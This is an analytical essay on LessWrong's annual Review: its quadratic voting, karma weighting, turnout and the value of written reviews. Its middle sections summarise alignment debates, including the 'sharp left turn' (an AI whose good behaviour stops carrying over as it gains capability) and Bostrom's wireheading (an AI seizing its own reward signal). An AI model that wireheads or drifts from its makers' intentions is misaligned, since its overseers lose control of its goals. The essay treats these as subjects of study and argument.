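| 1 | Good | 1 | 500 |
| 4 | Quite important | 10 | 50 |
| 9 | Extremely important | 45 | 11 |

This is a form of quadratic voting, in which a vote uses points roughly in proportion to the square of its strength. Raising a vote from 0 to 1 takes one point, and raising it from 8 to 9 takes nine. A user who gives eleven posts a 9 has only five points left, so it makes sense to save the top score for posts that stand out.

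Suppose Ana gives five posts a 9, twenty posts a 4 and 75 posts a 1. These votes use 225, 200 and 75 points, which add up to her full budget of 500. If she then gives another post a 9 and five more a 1, her total rises to 550. The site divides the points used on each vote by 1.1 and converts the results back into scores. Her 9s become about 8.6, her 4s about 3.8 and her 1s about 0.94. Going over budget weakens her votes only slightly, so she can vote as she likes without adding up the points.

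Most voters never reach the 500-point limit. About 60% of voters in the 2023 Review voted on fewer than six posts, and five votes of 9 use only 225 points, so these voters could give a 9 to every post they liked without running out. One user complained that 500 points was far too many because only very active users could use them all.

Heavy voters can also gain by voting tactically. Only the differences between posts affect the ranking, so giving every other post a −1 helps a user's favourites. In the comments on *2020 Review*, a user noted that marking down almost all of the 122 finalists would use about 122 points and leave three quarters of the budget. A voter could use 360 points to give eight posts a 9 each and 114 points to give each of the others a −1. The eight favourites would then be ten ahead of the rest instead of nine. The user wished there were no −1 option and guessed, without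 doing the full maths, that the problem would go away if the smallest negative vote were −3, which takes six points.

The gain is small, but the practice makes the results harder to interpret. A −1 is supposed to mean that a post was misleading, harmful or unimportant, and a later reader can't tell whether the voter thought so or was just voting efficiently. After the first round, one voter admitted subtracting 2 from every score for this kind of reason. Another commenter proposed that the site subtract each user's average score automatically, which would remove the incentive. Raemon wanted a positive vote to keep meaning that someone liked the post.

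In the first round, the team meant to show posts in random order, but for half the voting period the site listed those with the fewest nominations first, and 15% to 30% more people voted on the posts near the top. One voter used 10,000 points, and the team threw out the ballot because scaling it down would have reduced most of its votes to zero. Another voter used 465 points to give a single post −30, which the current buttons don't allow. The median post had only 17 voters, so two or three people could move it about ten places. Pace advised readers not to agonise over whether a post was 42nd or 43rd.

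### Multiplying votes by karma

The site gives some users' votes more weight than others'. After the first round, the team opened the vote to users with less than 1,000 karma, but mostly relied on the votes of those with more. It later settled on counting votes from users with at least 1,000 karma three times as much as other users' votes.

For the 2023 Review, the team replaced this cliff with a gradual scale that multiplies each vote by the user's strong vote power, the amount of karma their strong upvote adds to a post. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users reach about 6 fairly quickly, most long-term users have 8 or 9, and a few have as much as 14. Each further step takes roughly twice as much karma as the last.

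A user's vote is multiplied by their strong vote power. A vote of 4 adds 4 points to a post's total when it comes from a user with almost no karma, 24 from a user with a strong vote power of 6, 32 to 36 from most long-term users, and 56 from the few at the top. A top user who calls a post good adds 14 points, more than a newcomer adds by calling it extremely important.

Raemon had thought the old rule gave too much power to people with 1,000 karma and too little to those who had shown good judgement for much longer. The new scale is fairer to people in the middle. A user with 100 karma has a strong vote power of 3, so a user with 1,000 now counts for twice as much instead of three times. But a user with 1,000 karma now counts for six times as much as one with no karma, up from three, and the most powerful users count for up to 14 times as much.

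The team publishes each vote as the user cast it, before the multiplication, because people could otherwise guess from the size of the number who had voted. Readers can add up the published votes and see roughly where the weighting changed the order, but they can't test a different weighting because they don't know who cast each vote.

### How many people take part

The site team reported these figures, though it left some out in some years:

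| Posts from | Posts written | Nominated | Finalists | Reviewers | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,703 | – | 75 | 39 | 59 |
| 2019 | – | – | 116 | – | 88 |
| 2020 | – | 400 | 121 | – | 211 |
| 2021 | 4,506 | 452 | 149 | – | 238 |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 168 | – | – |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 100 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 94 | 363 |

The columns aren't fully consistent. In 2018 a post could reach the vote without a review, and the last two figures for finalists leave out posts whose vote totals were not positive. The team has also counted nominations in different ways. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023), which announced the start of that review's discussion phase, gave 339 nominated posts for 2022 and 291 for 2021, while the results posts, *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024) and *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023), gave 579 and 452. The 579 figure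 includes every post with a preliminary vote, and the 339 and 291 figures probably cover only posts with enough votes to go forward.

In the 2023 Review, users nominated 10.6% of the year's posts, and 3.3% received a review and a positive vote total. The fifty winners made up 0.8% of all posts. For 2024, these shares rose to 13.9%, 4.1% and 1.0%, mainly because people had written 23% fewer posts. Users examine about the same share of posts in the Review as moderators curate, then reject most of the posts they examined.

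The number of voters rose almost sevenfold between the first round and the 2023 Review, then fell by 11%. Even at its peak, it was small for a site that emails curated posts to more than 30,000 people. Most voters also cast fewer than the six votes that the organisers asked for. In the 2023 Review, 161 people (39% of voters) cast all six, and in 2024, 135 people (37%) did. The team has tried small rewards for voting on six posts, including a "Good Citizen Stamp" and an icon on the front page.

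A few authors do very well. In the 2024 Review, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came first and wrote six of the fifty winning posts.

The Review of posts from 2025 should open in early December 2026. The last six rounds all began between 1 and 5 December, and their results came out in the first week of February. LessWrong's overview, last updated in January 2026, did not yet list a launch post for the new round. If the team keeps to its usual timetable and rules, the results will appear in early February 2027, and people who joined after the start of 2025 will not be able to vote.

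### When two groups of voters chose different winners

In the 2020 Review, the winner depended on whose votes the team counted. Among all voters, the landslide winner was the announcement of microCOVID.org, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 in small units that people could add up. Users with more than 1,000 karma put Cotra's draft report on AI timelines first, and so did members of the Alignment Forum, by a wide margin.

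The team's main table showed only the votes of users with more than 1,000 karma, with a link to everyone else's. In the comments on *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), a reader who had missed the link objected that restricting the vote would be fair, but inviting everyone to vote and then ignoring most of them was not. Raemon pointed out the link and the reader apologised, but also suggested that the team commit to a fixed weight, such as counting experienced users' votes twice. MicroCOVID would have won whether those votes counted twice or three times.

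Raemon thought perhaps both posts should get extra prize money. That was reasonable, because the two groups may have been rewarding different things. Several people asked whether a risk calculator, however useful, counted as intellectual progress, and whether anyone would want to read about it in a book. A forecasting method for AI is a more obvious candidate for a permanent collection, but it probably helped fewer people that year. The reader who had objected also thought it natural that users with more karma would favour technical work on alignment.

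The choice of voters hardly mattered lower down. The two groups agreed on the top ten except for which of two posts came tenth and which came 11th. In the 2019 Review, the two groups had no major differences in either the top ten or the top fifty.

Another user feared that posts about AI would crowd out everything else because so many readers now came to the site for AI. AI posts took four of the top ten places in the first round, eight in the 2022 Review and four again in the 2023 Review. The subject clearly affects the results, but AI posts haven't permanently taken over the top of the list.

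### Whether karma should count

Weighting votes makes most sense for technical posts, because someone who has spent years discussing alignment is more likely than a casual reader to notice that an argument repeats an old mistake. It also makes it harder for a crowd to take over the vote, although the rule about account age already does much to prevent that. In a discussion of the EA Forum's similar system, under *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, a user argued that weighted votes had kept a growing site from "regressing to the internet mean", but accepted that they also make it harder for outsiders to join in.

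The main objection to the Review is that it is partly meant to correct karma, yet karma determines whose corrections count. People get karma by writing things that readers like at the time, so if the site's regular readers share a blind spot, the users who have gained most from it will also have the most power in the vote. Prolific authors tend to have the most karma, which gives them a lot of influence over a contest that may include their own posts. In the first round they couldn't vote for their own posts, but they could vote against competing ones.

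The first round provides some evidence against this worry. Every voter had at least 1,000 karma, yet their ranking was only moderately correlated with the posts' karma, so people who have done well under the ordinary system can still disagree with it a year later. But this doesn't show that they would notice a mistake that nearly all of them share. The site needs voters who differ from its regulars to catch such a mistake, and it has few of them. In the 2019 Review, 61 of the 88 voters (69%) had more than 1,000 karma, and counting their votes three times would have given them 87% of the voting power.

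Weighting therefore seems defensible but not very important for deciding which posts make the top fifty. It does more harm when the team publishes only one ranking, as it did for 2023. The 2020 results showed that voters as a whole and the most experienced voters had different favourites, so readers could look into why. A single weighted list would have put microCOVID first and hidden the disagreement. The team could protect individual voters and still publish separate totals for a few large groups, as it did for 2020.

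## What written reviews added to old arguments

A vote total shows how much people valued a post but not why. If a post did badly, a later reader can't tell from the total whether it contained a mistake or was only dull. A written review can give the reason and report what has happened since the post appeared, though it may just say that the post was good.

### Fifty reviews of posts from 2024

LessWrong lists each year's reviews on one page, which displays only the opening of the longer ones. This table sorts the first 50 reviews on the 2024 list by the main point of that opening:

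| Main point | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Endorsement | 23 |
| New objection | 13 |
| Author's self-review | 5 |
| Later evidence | 2 |
| Correction of a factual claim | 1 |
| Something else | 6 |

The counts are rough because many reviewers praise a post and then add a reservation. The list also isn't in random order, and self-reviews seem to be more common further down.

Just under half of the 50 reviews mainly praise the post, but some of this praise shows that someone used an idea, which votes can't do. One person had started editing Wikipedia because of a post, and another had changed their mind about whether it makes sense to stay with a very sick spouse.

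The objections are often specific. One post said that functioning democracies stop a majority from tyrannising everyone else by giving each major faction something like a veto. A reviewer replied that this is only one method, and not the most common, citing the United Kingdom as a counterexample. The only correction came from a biologist who works on inducing meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. A post on human enhancement had said that scientists could now repeat this process over several generations in the laboratory. The biologist called the claim premature and reported that the method still wasn't ready in early 2026.

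Reviews sometimes change votes. One reviewer assessed a post attacking "counting arguments", the arguments that training will probably give an AI the wrong goal because so many goals fit the training data. According to the post, the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn anything general, since many wrong functions fit the data too. The reviewer grudgingly gave the post a 9, the top score, because the point seemed important, but later cut the score to 1 in response to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher.

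### Byrnes on the sharp left turn

Byrnes had written one of the longest reviews of the previous year. It was about a prediction that Nate Soares made in 2022 and called the "sharp left turn". Soares expected that an AI would eventually begin to master fields far outside its training, and that the good behaviour its makers had seen until then would not carry over. He compared this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but did not stop them from inventing condoms once they were clever enough to understand this.

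In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with human evolution. Pope thought that humans had advanced so quickly because they could pass on what they learned, while other animals could pass on very little. Language models already learn from human writing, so Pope saw no reason to expect the same sudden advance from them.

Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) reviews Pope's post together with six others from both sides. Byrnes objects that passing on ideas is only part of how people make progress, because they also have to pick out the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new information.

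A comment under Pope's post had used the same example in 2023, in almost the same words. Pope replied that an AI can teach itself in any field where it is better at judging answers than at producing them. The argument stopped in the comments, but Byrnes resumed it in the review by quoting this reply and adding that human judgement also improves with practice, even when nothing outside confirms it.

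Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution was a poor comparison and offered a replacement. In Byrnes's story, a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to leave as many descendants as possible. Ev gives them a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain, tests them in Africa and finds that the design works. When Ev returns in 2025, people are drinking Coca-Cola, using contraceptives and playing video games. They never wanted descendants for their own sake. If they had, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. Ev knew this from the tests, but it did little harm then because humans had not yet invented the things that would tempt them away from having children. Byrnes thinks the makers of an AI that keeps inventing things could be surprised in the same way.

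The other side's best argument, which Byrnes takes from Beren Millidge, is that people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned human preferences could likewise apply them to tasks that no human can do.

Byrnes concludes that much depends on supervision. People can correct the AI as new options appear if they stay involved at every step, but if it keeps learning by itself, it may lose its good intentions because of what it discovers. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic. The review replaces a dispute about evolution with a clearer question about future AI systems.

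The moderator who curated the review thought it described and advanced the state of the argument. In the comments, one reader found it reassuring that AI was improving gradually as developers used more computing power. Byrnes answered that humans have much the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, yet have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons, so the change in question isn't about computing power. After several replies, the reader concluded that they mostly agreed and explained that the original comment was a response to arguments made elsewhere.

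Pope doesn't seem to have joined in, although he had replied to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that it greatly misunderstood his post. A few days after publishing the review, Byrnes decided that it hadn't quite captured the optimists' position and set out a better version in a comment. The edits to the review itself are mostly to terminology, so readers who skip the comments will see only the weaker account.

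Part of the review is also out of date. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, and joked that this might have changed in the past few hours. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The review is itself a post from 2025, so users can nominate and review it in the next round.

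### Kosoy on what Bostrom meant

Vanessa Kosoy wrote many of the reviews of posts from 2024, and the organiser who announced the results was glad that she covered subjects other reviewers tended to neglect. One of her reviews begins by calling Alex Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) "deeply confused".

Turner had criticised a passage about wireheading in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its job. Turner called the passage nonsense, arguing that rewarding a system during training doesn't make it want reward. Byrnes makes a similar point about people, who can know that cocaine would feel good and still not want any.

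Kosoy replied that Bostrom was describing an AI that keeps learning while in use and plans for long-term results. There are good reasons to want such an AI, such as defending against other AIs. Turner's argument is mainly about chatbots that learn from human ratings, which don't seem to work this way, so it can't refute Bostrom's claim.

Commenters had partly made this point in 2024. One defended Turner by pointing to disclaimers at the top of the post saying it was not an argument for optimism about future systems. Another replied that someone who calls Bostrom's statement nonsense has to discuss the systems Bostrom was talking about. Kosoy's review went further by describing those systems and explaining why people might build them, though Turner could still be right about chatbots.

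### Davis on writing both sides

The organiser also named Zack M. Davis the most disagreed-with reviewer of the year, but disagreed with Davis less than the voters did. The organiser said that at least one of Davis's reviews had influenced their own votes, which few other reviews had done.

Davis also reviewed several of their own posts, including *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, the invented dialogue about alignment that placed higher than most real ones. Davis was proud of it but disappointed that it had been necessary. They had bet that one author writing both parts could do better than the people actually having the argument, and they thought that Simplicia, the more optimistic character, understood things that Matthew Barnett did not. Later readers can tell from this which dispute to compare the dialogue with, since Barnett and MIRI had been arguing about GPT-4 that same month.

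When the series came up again a year later, Davis explained that the optimist had a fool's name to show that Davis was exploring doubts about the usual case for pessimism, not staking a reputation on them. Without this explanation, a newcomer might well think Davis considered the character's arguments foolish.

A commenter under Byrnes's review ranked it alongside these dialogues as the most progress anyone had made, at least in public, in understanding why people disagree so much about alignment. Some reviewers dislike the dialogue form, though. One complained that writers often invent an opponent who is meant to be wrong, and end up refuting a position nobody holds. Another thought dialogues were defensible only between real people with different views.

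### When later evidence arrives

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* attacked the usual reasons for thinking that research into the inner workings of AI models would make AI safer. It came 26th in the 2023 Review. In a self-review, its author admitted that some of its claims were now incorrect. The author had also become more hopeful about the research, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which split the activity inside a model into many separate features that researchers then try to interpret. The author still stood by the post's claims about priorities.

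A year later, reviewers were praising posts that questioned the theory behind these tools. In that theory, a model has more features than it has room for, so some of them have to overlap. One reviewer pointed out that the overlaps carry a lot of meaning, whereas if lack of space were the only reason for them, it shouldn't matter which features overlap. Another sceptic thought the field had since moved towards the view in their post, and wished they had been more confident.

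Sparse autoencoders could be useful even if the theory is wrong. But these later doubts are in reviews of other posts, so someone who reads the 2023 post and its self-review would have to know to look for them.

Other authors checked their posts against later events. In 2024, one had collected evidence that language models might not be capable of general reasoning. Eighteen months later, the author found that almost all of the evidence they had considered most compelling had stopped applying to the leading models within four months. Someone who read only the original post would get a badly outdated view of the evidence.

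The result of even a simple check can depend on how the reviewer does it. Two reviewers tested the share tips in a 2023 post about making money from AI. One took six large companies that a contributor had suggested and found a return of 60% a year, far better than the S&P 500 index. The other included most of the companies in the post and got about 36% for 2024, which they considered roughly on par with the index.

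### Where later readers find a review

Showing reviews on the Best of LessWrong page and the front page mainly helps the fifty winning posts. Of the 196 posts from 2024 that received a review and a positive vote total, 146 did not win, so their reviews mostly stay in the comments. If the vote works as intended, those 146 include many of the posts with the most serious faults.

Pope's post came 127th, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. Byrnes's review is also a separate post, so someone reading Pope's is most likely to find it through the list of later posts that link there. Raemon's *2023 Longform Reviews* (2025), a tag page, collects four reviews published this way. Such reviews can attract a lot of discussion, which then takes place away from the post under review. The page shows 80 comments on John Wentworth's review and 26 on Byrnes's, but only four on one by Dmitry Vaintrob.

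An author can reach later readers more reliably by editing the post. One author reread a whole series for the 2024 Review and edited six of the posts to replace "homunculus", a term that had bothered them since publication, with "Active Self". They also clarified a passage about preferences, added a figure and listed the changes. Another reviewer noted that Abram Demski had edited his post arguing that existing AI systems count as AGI. Demski added a summary of commenters' objections and largely agreed that current systems lacked some important abilities. Such edits are especially useful because readers can see what changed.

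### How well reviews check the truth

LessWrong waits before reviewing posts partly so that people have time to find flaws, but this only works if someone looks for them. Only about a hundred people write reviews each year, and many explain what a post meant to them without checking whether it was right. One reviewer recommended a post for debunking a popular theory in psychology, but said they hadn't checked the post's argument in detail. They had other reasons to think the theory was wrong.

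Sometimes few or no readers are qualified to check a post. One person asked for a review of a post on cognitive enhancement because they didn't feel able to write a good one themselves, and suggested four people who might. Another argued against an article on a biological threat partly because so few readers worked in the field. Only seven people gave medicine as their profession in the site's 2024 survey. This suggests the article was less useful to LessWrong's readers, but it also means very few of them could have found a mistake in it.

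Popularity can also influence the reviews that are supposed to correct for it. One reviewer thought a technique was too obvious to vote for, but gave the post a positive vote anyway, partly because it had 241 upvotes. This was reasonable, since the upvotes and the disagreement in the comments suggested that the idea wasn't obvious to everyone, but it also meant that the post's original popularity brought it more support a year later.

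A more worrying case is a 2023 post by a writer called Elizabeth, which accused vegan advocates in the effective altruism movement of not seeking the truth. One reviewer voted against it as strongly as possible because they thought it too often misrepresented the people it quoted. The reviewer asked the post's supporters whether they had checked its sources. The post still came 23rd in the vote. The voters may have checked the sources and disagreed with the reviewer, but the post's rank doesn't show whether they did.

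Many reviewers also know the authors or work with them. One disclosed that their review was "hardly impartial", because they had guided the work and it built on their own. Another, who worked at METR, suspected that the job had affected their opinion of a joke about AI companies' safety policies. These disclosures help, but readers can't tell how many reviewers with similar ties didn't mention them. Authors who review their own posts at least usually make their interest obvious, as one did by first saying that the post was very good and that they had written it.

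The team has tried to attract more criticism. Raemon asked for more reviews, "especially critical ones", and at least one person wrote a negative review as a result. The organiser's praise for Davis may also encourage people who expect to be unpopular. But the team doesn't assign reviewers, so a post gets an expert critic only if one volunteers.

Members of the team also disagree about what the annual review is for. In 2023 the team closed the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley, and published its reasons. A reviewer asked why the team was now running a conference campus, which looked like a more expensive version of the same thing. A staff member replied that the campus charged for most of what it offered and had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, while the offices had given more than 100 people almost permanent access.

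Another member of the team thought posts like this didn't belong in the annual review, because they were mostly about the community itself and taught no general lessons. The person who first envisioned the review disagreed, saying it was deliberately open-ended and also meant to help people reflect on what had happened on LessWrong. They thought the question of which institutions a community should build would always matter, even if the post that raised it did not.

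Reviewing that post was worthwhile because the reviewer's question led to information that the original didn't contain. That is a weaker answer to people who want the annual review to catch errors. Of the 671 posts from 2024 that users nominated, 475 didn't get both a review and a positive vote total. Users never nominated another 4,155 posts, and a false claim in one of those would probably have gone unnoticed.
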